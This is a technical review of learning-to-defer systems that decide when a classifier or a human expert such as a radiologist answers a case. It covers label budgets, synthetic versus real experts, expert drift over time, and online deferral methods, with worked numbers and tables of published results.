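A hospital that considers deferral has two simpler options, which are to let the classifier answer every case or to let the radiologist do so. Let $B$ be the accuracy of the better option, $A_{\text{full}}$ the system accuracy after training on complete expert predictions, and $A_{\text{few}}$ the system accuracy after training on a small label budget. The share of the gain that survives is

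$$G = \frac{A_{\text{few}} - B}{A_{\text{full}} - B}$$

The share of accuracy kept is high almost automatically. Suppose the better option is right on 80% of cases and a fully trained system on 85%. A hospital that collects no expert predictions for training and uses the better option already keeps 94% of the full accuracy. A system that keeps 99% is right on 84.15% of cases, so it keeps 83% of the 5-point gain. If the better option were right on 84%, the same system would keep only 15% of the gain, and at 84.5% it would be worse than not deferring at all.

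The gain-kept measure is flawed too, because it leaves out the expert's time. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests on the Chaoyang images of colon tissue, half of the expert predictions were missing. The classifier answered 54% of the cases, two pathologists answered the rest, and the system was right on 90.1%. The better pathologist is right on 91%, so the system was no more accurate than she is, but working alone she would have had to read every image. A fairer baseline would send her as many images as the two pathologists read, chosen at random, and leave the rest to the classifier, which would give about 86% accuracy.

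### Published results on one scale

The table converts the published results as far as possible using the printed numbers. For Nguyen and colleagues' averaged scores, the baseline is a random split between the classifier (82%) and the better pathologist (91%), which averages 86.5%.

| Method and dataset | Labels per expert | Share of training set | Gain kept | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hemmer and colleagues, CIFAR-100, weaker expert | 120 | 0.3% | at most 98% | synthetic |
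| Hemmer and colleagues, CIFAR-100, stronger expert | 120 | 0.3% | at most 88% | synthetic |
| Hemmer and colleagues, chest X-rays | 12 | 0.6% | unknown | real |
| Bary and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 1,500 | 3% | 40% to 76% | simulated from real labels |
| Bary and colleagues, HAM10000 | 840 | 10.5% | 98% to 110% | synthetic |
| Nguyen and colleagues, Chaoyang | about 2,000 | 50% | 118% | real |
| Nguyen and colleagues, Chaoyang | about 1,200 | 30% | 64% | real |
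| Ramgolam and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.2% | unknown | synthetic |
| DeSalvo and colleagues, ten datasets | varies | under 40% | unknown | synthetic |
| Charusaie and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | varies | varies | unknown | synthetic |

Hemmer and colleagues built the stronger of their synthetic experts to be right on at least 90% of images, so a system can gain at most 10 percentage points over that expert. Keeping 98.8% of the full accuracy therefore means losing at least 1.2 of those points.

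For the radiologist, the main text gives no absolute accuracies, but *Who Should Predict?* supports a rough estimate. On the same X-ray finding, a system trained with Mozannar and Sontag's loss reached 90.8%, and the readers alone probably reached about 89.4%. If Hemmer and colleagues' full system had the same accuracy, keeping 99.1% of it would mean 90.0%, or 43% of the gain over the readers alone. The same calculation for Raghu and colleagues' algorithm, which kept 98.8%, leaves only 4% of the gain. These figures come from different readers, so they mainly show that a system can keep about 99% of its accuracy and still lose most of the gain when the gain is about one point.

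The share of the gain that is kept is also unstable when the gain is small. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Bary and colleagues' framework kept 99.6% of the strongest joint method's accuracy but only 40% of its gain over the best expert. That gain was 0.67 percentage points, and the framework's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.21 points across runs, enough to move the share by about 31 points in either direction.

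Values above 100% mean the method with fewer labels beat the comparison method with complete labels. On HAM10000 with a ResNet-18, about half of the comparison method's apparent eight-point gain comes from extra training of its classifier rather than from the experts.

Ramgolam and colleagues, DeSalvo and colleagues, and Charusaie and colleagues show the accuracy with complete expert predictions only in graphs. Ramgolam and colleagues give the other accuracies as numbers, but they compare their systems mainly with the classifier, which was less accurate than the experts. On CIFAR-10, the best system gained 12.8 points over the classifier and 7.1 over the experts. On the traffic signs, the gains were 18.1 and 6.0 points.

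### Labels that the headline figures leave out

The budgets exclude the ground-truth labels. Hemmer and colleagues' twelve readings come on top of at least 5,600 by the panel, three for each training X-ray. They also started from a network already trained on CheXpert, a much larger collection of X-rays with automatic labels. A hospital that already has ground-truth labels needs no extra readings to produce them, but one that starts with unlabelled images needs far more than twelve readings.

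Developers also use expert predictions to choose between versions of a system. *Who Should Predict?* measured system accuracy on a validation set after every pass through the training data and kept the best version. The validation set was a tenth of each dataset, which for the X-ray data meant about 440 images, each with a radiologist's reading. Ramgolam and colleagues set aside 5,000 CIFAR-10 images for validation. Choosing a version by system accuracy on all of them would take 50,000 predictions from the ten experts, compared with 1,000 for training. These predictions are easy to overlook when the experts are synthetic, because they cost nothing.

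Two papers account better for the expert labels used to tune or select a model. Bary and colleagues include the tuning labels in their count. Nguyen and colleagues report the last version of the model from each training run, so they need no expert predictions to choose a version.

Methods that transfer knowledge between experts also depend on the other experts' labels. Even *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* needs a context set from each of them.

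### Predictions needed to check the result

A hospital should not rely on a deferral system before testing it, and a test requires the radiologist's predictions on cases that the system did not train on. To estimate an accuracy $p$ to within a margin $\epsilon$ with 95% confidence takes about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\; p\,(1-p)}{\epsilon^2}$$

randomly chosen cases with a ground-truth label. For an accuracy near 90% and a margin of two percentage points, this is about 860. The training budgets of 12, 100, 120 and 840 labels in the table are all smaller. With 120 predictions the margin is about five points, and with twelve it is 17.

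Confirming that deferral helps can take even more expert labels than training the system. Suppose the system is 1.4 points more accurate than the radiologist alone, and on 5% of cases one of them is right and the other wrong. Then it takes about 980 test cases just to bring the margin of error down to the size of the gain. Cross-validation repeatedly trains on one part of the labels and tests on the rest. This lets a developer use each label for both training and testing, but it does not make an estimate from a small sample more precise.

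The test set in Hemmer and colleagues' experiment contains about 470 of the radiologist's readings, almost forty times as many as the twelve in the headline result.

### Why synthetic experts make the task easier

Alves and colleagues, who created the FiFAR fraud dataset, think collecting real expert predictions for large datasets is currently unfeasible, and most researchers simulate them. They usually fix the simulated expert's accuracy for each class. For example, Charusaie and colleagues simulate an expert for CIFAR-10 that is perfect on five classes and guesses on the other five, so a table with ten entries describes this expert completely.

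Such a table takes very few labels to fill in. With two labels per class, an expert who guesses on a class has a 1% chance of getting both right, so twenty labels have a 95% chance of identifying all five weak classes. Ramgolam and colleagues' experts are always right on some classes and always wrong on the others, so one label per class, or ten in total, is enough to tell which are which. The smallest budget in their experiments was twenty labels.

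A person's accuracy varies less sharply from class to class. If a radiologist's accuracy is between 85% and 95% on every class, estimating it to within five points takes about 140 labels per class, or 1,400 for ten classes. These estimates would still miss differences in accuracy within a class.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, from May 2026, still includes tests with simulated experts. These tests have six classes and three experts, one of whom knows classes 3 and 4 while another guesses on everything. DeSalvo and colleagues defend class-based experts as a way to control the evaluation and keep it consistent with earlier work. Such experts are reasonable for checking whether an algorithm behaves as its theory predicts, but they are little help in estimating how many labels a human expert would have to provide.

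*Who Should Predict?* applies the same methods to simulated and human experts, so the two can be compared. One baseline defers whenever the classifier's confidence is low, without learning where the expert is strong. The table compares this baseline with the paper's own method, which trains on complete expert predictions.

| Dataset | Expert | Confidence only | Trained on expert predictions | Difference in points |
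|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, expert perfect on five classes | synthetic | 74.7% | 79.5% | +4.8 |
| CIFAR-10H | real | 96.6% | 96.9% | +0.3 |
| Hate speech | real | 92.6% | 92.4% | −0.2 |
| ImageNet-16H, least distorted | real | 91.0% | 91.2% | +0.2 |
| ImageNet-16H, most distorted | real | 75.6% | 75.5% | −0.1 |
| Chest X-rays, collapsed lung | real | 97.2% | 97.6% | +0.4 |
| Chest X-rays, airspace opacity | real | 89.9% | 91.3% | +1.4 |

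Learning about the expert adds almost five points in the simulation but at most 1.4 points on the real data. If complete expert predictions add so little, a method that needs only a few of them can preserve only a small gain, and the cheapest solution may be to collect none and defer based on confidence.

However, this comparison may understate how much a system can learn from an individual expert. In the chest X-ray and hate-speech data, the "expert" is an annotator chosen at random for each case. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) samples its chest X-ray readings the same way. Mixing annotators averages out their individual strengths, so a system has less to learn than it would from one radiologist.

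### Datasets with real individual predictions

A few public datasets record which person made each prediction, and each of them restricts what researchers can test.

| Dataset | Cases | People | Source of the ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH chest X-rays | 4,374 | 22 radiologists, each with a part of the images | panel of three radiologists per image |
| Chaoyang | 6,160 | 3 pathologists, all images | majority vote of the same three |
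| MiceBone | 7,240 | 79 annotators, 8 of whom labelled every image | majority vote |
| CIFAR-10H | 10,000 | 2,571 people, 200 images each | original CIFAR-10 labels |

The X-ray collection is the closest to the hospital setting, but its radiologists have few images in common. Nguyen and colleagues note that this makes it difficult to form a test set for several experts, so both they and Hemmer and colleagues study the one radiologist with 2,350 readings.

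In the Chaoyang data, each pathologist casts one of the three votes that decide whether she is correct, which can inflate her accuracy considerably. If three people answered yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, each would agree with the majority 75% of the time. The effect is probably smaller in Chaoyang, which has four categories and trained pathologists, but the third pathologist's 99% accuracy still partly reflects agreement with her own vote.

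The MiceBone images are patches cut from 35 scans of only six mice. Many of them must resemble each other closely, so 7,240 patches contain less information about an annotator than the same number of independent cases would.

CIFAR-10H has the most participants but only 200 labels from each. The average participant is right on 94.9% of images, and so makes about ten errors, or one per class. That is enough to estimate a person's overall accuracy to within about three points, but not to learn which classes they tend to get wrong, let alone to train on some of the labels and test on the rest.

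No dataset in the table has tens of thousands of predictions from one professional. Researchers can therefore test small budgets on real experts, but they cannot measure how much a system would gain from having one expert's predictions for every image in a dataset the size of CIFAR-100.

### The cost in hours

Suppose a hospital wants to add one radiologist and has 40,000 X-rays, the number of training images in Hemmer and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment. Nguyen and colleagues quote an average of fifty cases a day, which is 9.6 minutes per case in an eight-hour day.

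| Purpose | Readings | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Complete expert predictions | 40,000 | 6,400 |
| Small label budget | 120 | 19 |
| Test to within two points | 860 | 138 |
| Ground truth, three readers per image | 120,000 | 19,200 |

The hours are probably too high, because the average is for clinical work, not for answering a single question about an image. At one minute per image, the complete set would take 667 hours and the small budget two. But labels collected in a hurry might not reflect how the radiologist performs when later working with the system. The radiologist in the misdiagnosis report behind that average had interpreted 162 cases in one day, and even that pace allowed about three minutes per case.

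The relative saving depends on which labels the hospital counts, not on the reading speed. For training alone, 120 readings instead of 40,000 is a reduction by a factor of 333. With the test included, the totals are 980 and 40,860, and the factor falls to 42. In Hemmer and colleagues' smaller collection of 1,900 training X-rays, using twelve training readings instead of a complete set reduces the total only by a factor of about three, because 860 of the remaining 872 readings are for the test.

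If the hospital also has to create the ground truth, the saving for the large collection is 25% (120,980 readings instead of 160,860). The same ground truth can be reused for every later radiologist, so the saving grows with the number of radiologists. It is about 61% for five radiologists who each need their own predictions and test.

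## When the expert changes after the labels were collected

The benefit of needing fewer expert labels lasts only as long as the radiologist performs as she did when she read the training X-rays. Expert drift is a change over time in how often, or on which cases, an expert is correct. It can happen over years as a radiologist gains experience, or over hours as she gets tired.

### What an outdated estimate costs

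Artificial predictions make drift more harmful because they apply an estimate of the expert's behaviour at labelling time to every training case. In Hemmer and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, 120 expert predictions determined the artificial predictions for the other 39,880 images. If the expert later gets worse at one kind of image, all the artificial predictions for that kind become outdated at once. Adding 120 new expert predictions to the old data would barely help, since they would make up only 0.3% of the total. The developer has to retrain the system on recent expert predictions alone, as for a new expert. Tailor and colleagues' population method needs only a new context set, not retraining.

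Suppose the classifier is right on 85% of X-rays, and the radiologist was right on 90% when she labelled the training cases but is now right on 75%. The system still defers to her, so each deferred case now has a 25% chance of error, compared with 15% if the classifier had handled it. If the system defers 400 of 1,000 X-rays, the hospital expects 870 correct answers but gets 810, which is fewer than the 850 it would have got from the classifier alone.

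A hospital can feasibly collect a small set of expert labels again when the expert's performance changes. A radiologist would need about 800 working days to read 40,000 X-rays, so even a complete set of her predictions would probably mix her earlier and later performance.

To notice a fall in accuracy, the hospital has to compare her answers on deferred cases with the ground truth. For a fall from $p_0$ to $p_1$, the number of checked deferrals it needs is about

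$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

This formula allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 70 checked deferrals, a fall to 75% about 33, and a fall to 85% about 250. At twenty deferrals a day, the hospital can collect 70 in less than a week if it checks every case. If it establishes the ground truth for only one deferred case in ten, it needs seven weeks.

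The formula also assumes that the hospital knows the earlier accuracy exactly. If the 90% comes from 120 readings, detecting the fall to 80% takes about 240 checked deferrals. If it comes from 12 readings, no number of later cases is enough, because the old estimate is too uncertain. A method that needs very few labels therefore also makes it hard for the hospital to notice drift.

### Drift or different cases

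A radiologist's accuracy can fall even if her skill stays the same. Suppose she is right on 95% of clear X-rays and 65% of blurred ones. If one X-ray in six is blurred, her overall accuracy is 90%. If an ageing scanner blurs half of them, her accuracy drops to 80%.

The old labels are still valid in this situation, and a deferral rule that estimates her accuracy separately for clear and blurred images needs no new ones. If she has become worse at reading the same images, the old labels are wrong. To tell which has happened, the hospital has to compare her past and present accuracy on similar cases, which takes about 70 checked deferrals for each kind of image. It should compare deferred cases with earlier deferred cases, since deferred cases are not a random sample. The change in the annotators' ranking between MiceBone's training and test images could have either cause.

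The closest published test of few expert labels under changing conditions changes the cases but keeps the experts the same. *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* (Pearson, 2024) used synthetic analysts who review bank applications that a model has flagged as possible fraud. In the settings with scarce labels, each analyst had labelled 20%, 5% or 2.5% of the training cases. Pearson then added random noise to the features of 20% of the test cases.

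One of the two proposed systems sends any case unlike the training data directly to the analyst with the best average record. For such cases, the other system moves its estimate of an analyst's correctness towards that analyst's past average. With five analysts, one expert prediction per training case and strong noise, errors cost 4.83 units per 100 cases with the first system, 5.48 with the second and 5.89 with standard learning to defer.

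Both systems rely on averages from the training data, so an analyst's own drift would cause errors where the systems depend on those averages most. As of late 2026, no published test appears to cover an expert who changes after supplying only a few labels.

### How much experts drift

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy patients' images they correctly judged to be normal, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning, then returned to above 81% in the mid-afternoon. Their ability to find cancers did not change significantly. The study adjusted for the readers' experience, which suggests that different radiologists read at different hours, so the figures may not show how any one radiologist's specificity changed during the day.

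Studies of routine work differ on the direction of the change. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance whether they read short or long batches …*, analysed 2.9 million screening readings from Norway. Both correct and false alarms became rarer towards the end of a batch. The Hospitalist describes a US study of 97,671 mammograms read by 18 radiologists, and the Radiological Society of North America reports in *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs* that the odds of calling a patient back rose with every hour of the day. *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* found no significant effect of the day or the time of day on accuracy overall, although residents made more errors on some shifts. A hospital therefore cannot apply a published drift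 pattern to its own radiologists.

Mou and colleagues found that 18 of the 2,571 people who labelled CIFAR-10H had accuracy drops of more than 10 percentage points between their first and second hundred images. Nine of the 18 had passed the dataset's attention checks. If everyone had kept the average accuracy of 94.9% throughout, only about one such drop would be expected by chance. Large drops within a session are therefore real, but they affected fewer than 1% of these annotators.

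### A deferral rule that depends on time

A radiologist who reads fifty cases in eight hours reads only about a dozen in two hours, far too few to detect a dip before it is over. Mou and colleagues instead train the system to anticipate such changes. They add the time step $t$, a case's position in a session or working day, to the optimal rule. The system should defer exactly when

$$P_t(m_t=y \mid x) \;\geq\; \max_k P(y=k \mid x).$$

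Only the left side depends on time, because the classifier is equally accurate on a given X-ray at any hour. Time therefore matters only if the expert's accuracy crosses the classifier's. If the classifier is right on 85% of certain X-rays and the radiologist's accuracy on them falls from 95% to 88% during the day, the system should defer them all day. If it falls from 90% to 75%, the system should defer them in the morning and leave them to the classifier in the afternoon.

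The simpler of two versions has a separate deferral score for each time step, while all steps share the image network and the class scores. It uses Mozannar and Sontag's loss, with the expert's result and the deferral share for the current step. At the optimum, a radiologist with 90% accuracy in the morning gets a deferral share of 0.90/1.90, or 0.47, against 0.45 for the most likely class, so the system defers. In the afternoon, when accuracy falls to 75%, the shares are 0.43 and 0.49, so the system classifies the case itself. This version learns how accurate the expert usually is at each step, but it doesn't account for how the expert is doing today, and it has no deferral score for steps after the last one in training.

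The other version uses a recurrent network, which carries a running summary from one case to the next:

1. The image network converts the new case into an embedding.
2. The recurrent network combines the embedding with the summary of earlier cases and the expert's last known result, coded 1 if correct and 0 if not.
3. The updated summary determines the deferral score.

During training, the network receives the expert's true result at every step, but in use it receives a result only after a deferral and otherwise reuses the last known one.

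### Results with drifting annotators

For the CIFAR-10 test, Mou and colleagues chose three of the 18 annotators with large drops in accuracy. Annotator 454 was almost perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Annotator 1004's accuracy fell to about 15% and then recovered. Annotator 54 improved, stayed near perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. Mou and colleagues converted each person's record into an accuracy curve with 50 steps and simulated an expert who follows it.

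The table gives system accuracy in percent. The time-blind system is standard learning to defer, trained on all steps together. The last two rows use the annotators' 200 real answers instead of the simulated ones.

| | Annotator 454 | Annotator 1004 | Annotator 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-blind | 90.38 | 91.51 | 93.93 |
| Per-step | 93.83 | 93.52 | 94.86 |
| Recurrent | 93.70 | 93.66 | 94.84 |
| Recurrent, without feedback | 93.34 | 93.62 | 94.80 |
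| Time-blind, real answers | 87.7 | 89.0 | 95.3 |
| Recurrent, real answers | 91.5 | 90.8 | 96.1 |

In the simulation, both versions improve on the system that ignores time by 1 to 3.5 points. With the real answers, the recurrent version gains 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, and only the gain for annotator 54 could be due to chance.

The real answers are a weaker test than they appear, because the developers drew the accuracy curve from the same 200 answers. The result confirms that a curve over time describes these sessions reasonably well, even though it ignores which images a person finds hard. It does not show whether the curve would fit an annotator's next session. Annotator 1004's lapse came around the hundredth image, and there is little reason to expect the next one at the same point.

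Mou and colleagues simulated a radiologist's working week on chest X-rays from CheXpert. They took the pattern from 117,402 reports by radiology residents, whose drafts resembled the final reports less as the day went on, with some recovery around midday. They measured the system by AUROC, the probability that it scores a random image with a finding above a random image without it. When they used a separate model for each weekday, the average AUROC rose from 0.792 to 0.837 with the per-step version and to 0.836 with the recurrent one. With the pattern from the emergency department, it rose from 0.774 to 0.807 and 0.806, respectively.

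These gains depend on exaggerated drift. The developers first scaled the residents' pattern to the accuracy of real CheXpert radiologists, between 69.5% and 88.5%. At that scale, they found the drift too small to change the deferral decisions, so a time-dependent rule would have made little difference. They then amplified the drift until the simulated radiologist's accuracy ranged from about 50% to 100%, which they describe as a stress test.

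The hate-speech test used sequences of ten tweets and three invented accuracy curves, each of which crosses the classifier's accuracy of about 88%.

| Expert's accuracy | Time-blind | Per-step | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls steadily from 100% to 55% | 90.70% | 91.62% | 92.05% |
| Rises from 85% to 99%, then falls towards 60% | 91.14% | 92.37% | 92.48% |
| Rises from 65% to about 94% with practice | 93.03% | 93.43% | 93.90% |

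### What feedback adds

On CIFAR-10, most of the gain comes from the timetable. Without feedback on the expert's recent results, the recurrent version still gains 2.96 of its 3.32 points for annotator 454. Feedback adds the other 0.36 points, and it adds less than 0.05 for each of the other two annotators. This helps in hospitals, where the ground truth for a morning's cases rarely arrives before the afternoon. For annotator 454, feedback added 0.15 points when it arrived only every ten steps and 0.27 points when 30% of the results were reversed.

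Feedback matters more when the expert departs from the pattern seen in training. Mou and colleagues lowered the expert's accuracy by 15 points for five consecutive steps, at various places in the sequence, without retraining. During these dips, feedback added 0.58, 0.39 and 0.20 points for annotators 454, 1004 and 54. But the recurrent version's lead over the time-blind system shrank from 2.15 to 0.74 points for annotator 1004 and from 0.90 to 0.15 for annotator 54. The per-step version, which gets no feedback, did at least as well as the recurrent version at every depth of dip, so these tests don't show that feedback makes the recurrent version the better choice.

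The recurrent version was also less reliable after the trained sequence ended. Over ten additional steps, with annotator 54's accuracy ten points below its level at the last training step, it scored 1.58 points lower than the time-blind system. The per-step version, which reused its last deferral score, stayed 0.20 points ahead of the time-blind system.

### Drift increases the number of labels

Neither version reduces the need for expert predictions. Both require a training set with many cases, labels and expert predictions at every time step, and Mou and colleagues simulated their experts because no existing dataset provides this. On CIFAR-10, the simulated expert gave new answers each time a training sequence came up, for a total of nine million answers over 200 passes through 45,000 images.

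Estimating only an accuracy curve would take fewer readings. A margin of five percentage points requires about 140 readings per time step, or roughly 7,000 for 50 steps. A hospital that divides the working day into only four parts would need about 550. A hospital with a small label budget should at least spread its readings over the day, because twelve readings from one early morning measure only the expert's early-morning performance.

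The CIFAR-10 experiment in effect already generates its training data from a small record, since each curve comes from 200 real answers. The curves are rough because each point starts from an average over 20 answers, which has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points at an accuracy of 90%. The simulated tests treat the curves as exact, so they don't measure the harm from a badly estimated curve.

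Zhang and colleagues avoid collecting predictions at every step by assuming that the expert's accuracy follows a curve, rising during warm-up and then falling as the workload accumulates. During training, their method samples values for the curve's six parameters and reverses the expert's annotations with the probability that the curve implies. The system is then trained by reinforcement learning, with limits on how many cases it may defer. Linking fatigue to workload is realistic, because a radiologist tires from the cases she reads, including those the system sends her. But the approach depends on the assumed shape of the curve, and the mammography studies do not support a single shape.

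### Learning while the system runs

An online system updates its deferral rule after every case, so it needs no expert predictions beforehand. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* takes this approach with very little feedback, and allows the available experts to change from one case to the next. If the system answers a case itself, it observes only whether the answer was right. If it defers, it observes whether the chosen expert was right and what the consultation cost.

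With so little feedback, the system has to experiment. With probability $\gamma_t$ it picks at random among all possible actions, and it weights the observed result by the inverse of the action's probability, as DeSalvo and colleagues' algorithm does. In the main theorem, $\gamma_t$ is the smaller of 1/2 and $t^{-1/3}$, so about 10% of decisions are random at the thousandth case and 2% at the hundred-thousandth. The possible actions include every class label as well as every expert, so in a hospital some patients would receive a random diagnosis. A system that receives the true label of every case would not need to pick class labels at random, but it would still have to consult experts it currently rates poorly.

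The theorem limits regret, which is the system's total loss minus that of the best fixed linear rule in hindsight. Over $T$ cases, regret grows at most in proportion to $T^{2/3}$, so the bound on average regret per case shrinks as $T^{-1/3}$ and halves when there are eight times as many cases. The theorem also assumes that a single linear rule minimizes the surrogate loss on every case. Under drift, this requires inputs that reveal how each expert has changed, such as the time. Without them, a system can match the best fixed rule and still do worse than one that adapts. If a radiologist is right on 90% of cases in the first half of the year and 75% in the second, and the classifier is right on 85% throughout, the best fixed rule gives every case to the classifier and reaches 85%. A rule that switches from the radiologist to the classifier at midyear reaches 87.5%.

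A faster rate of $\sqrt{T}$ holds under an additional condition, but that condition excludes useful deferral. It requires one action to have nearly all of the total score. The class probabilities contribute 1 to this total and each expert contributes roughly their chance of being correct, so an expert can never have more than half of it. The condition therefore holds only when one class is almost certain and every available expert is nearly always wrong or very expensive.

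The drift experiment used 100,000 news articles in four categories and three simulated experts. Each expert began with perfect accuracy on two categories and guessed on the others. Their strengths then gradually moved to different categories, and their availability varied. The system's accuracy increased over the run, and the experts it chose were usually right, but the paper shows these results only in graphs. The experiment's schedule implies about 6,100 random decisions. The paper's test with human labels, on CIFAR-10H, kept the experts' abilities fixed.

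### Inferring changes from other experts

Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models*, avoid random decisions by modelling how experts change together. Their system forecasts numbers and consults an expert when the expert's expected squared error plus a fee is lower than its own. It starts from an archive of every available expert's past forecasts and the true values. In operation, it always observes the true value afterwards, but it observes an expert's forecast only if it consulted that expert.

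The model describes the experts by hidden quantities that change over time. A shared state moves all the forecasts, a private state moves only one expert's, and a hidden regime, such as normal or unusual demand, determines how both develop. If the system consults expert $k$ and the result deviates from the expected value $\mu_k$, it also updates its expectation for another expert $\ell$:

$$\mu_\ell^{+} = \mu_\ell + \frac{\sigma_{\ell k}}{\sigma_{kk}}\,(d_k-\mu_k), \qquad \sigma_{\ell\ell}^{+} = \sigma_{\ell\ell} - \frac{\sigma_{\ell k}^2}{\sigma_{kk}}$$

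Here $d_k$ is the observed difference between expert $k$'s forecast and a reference forecast, and $\sigma$ denotes variances and covariances within one regime. Suppose both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.8. If $d_k$ is 2 higher than expected, the system raises the difference it expects for the other expert by 1.6, and the variance of that difference falls from 1 to 0.36, so consulting one expert has provided much of the information that consulting the other would have given.

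Its regret guarantees compare it with a decision-maker who has the same information and may change the choice in every round, which is a stricter benchmark than a fixed rule. Regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$ if one of the candidate models is exact and the observed true values reveal whatever makes the experts' costs differ. It also grows at this rate if the archive is good enough to identify sufficiently accurate models before operation begins. Fatigue fits the first case badly because a patient's diagnosis doesn't reveal how tired the radiologist is.

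On three real time series, the method had a lower cost than all eight competing online methods.

| Time series | State-space method | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Delhi | 0.954 | 0.966 |
| Jena | 2.502 | 2.768 |
| Melbourne | 2.321 | 2.360 |

In the Delhi experiment, where each consultation had a fee, the method consulted an expert in only eight of 472 rounds. In a simulation with switching regimes and known parameters, allowing for the switches reduced the cost by 43%. The experts in the real time series were four simple statistical models, so a complete archive of their forecasts was easy to collect. A hospital with a small label budget doesn't have such an archive for its radiologists.

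### Noticing a recovery

A system may miss an expert's recovery because it observes her accuracy only on the cases it defers. Suppose it notices that the radiologist's accuracy has fallen to 75%, below the classifier's 85%, and stops deferring to her. After a holiday she is back at 90%, but the system's estimate stays at 75%, so the classifier keeps reading X-rays that she would read with accuracy five percentage points higher. In Mou and colleagues' recurrent version, her last result before the deferrals stopped remains in the input, so if it was an error, the network receives that error at every step. The learned timetable can still restart deferral, but only if she recovers at the usual time.

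The same problem arises when an expert starts working with the system. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* studies experts whose answers become useful once the system has learned to correct a consistent bias. Poor early results can lead the system to query these experts too little to learn the correction. The paper's algorithm therefore gives a bonus to experts whose corrected answers could still prove good.

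Mou and colleagues suggest occasional deferrals to gather feedback. The formula for detecting a fall can also be applied to a recovery, and it gives about 40 checked cases to detect a rise from 75% to 90%. If the radiologist has not recovered, these cases cause about four extra errors. If she has, about 80 further deferrals prevent as many errors. A hospital can avoid the extra errors by having her read the trial cases while still using the classifier's answers, which takes her less than one working day at fifty cases a day. If the hospital picks the cases at random, her readings can also serve as the up-to-date expert predictions for retraining the deferral rule.
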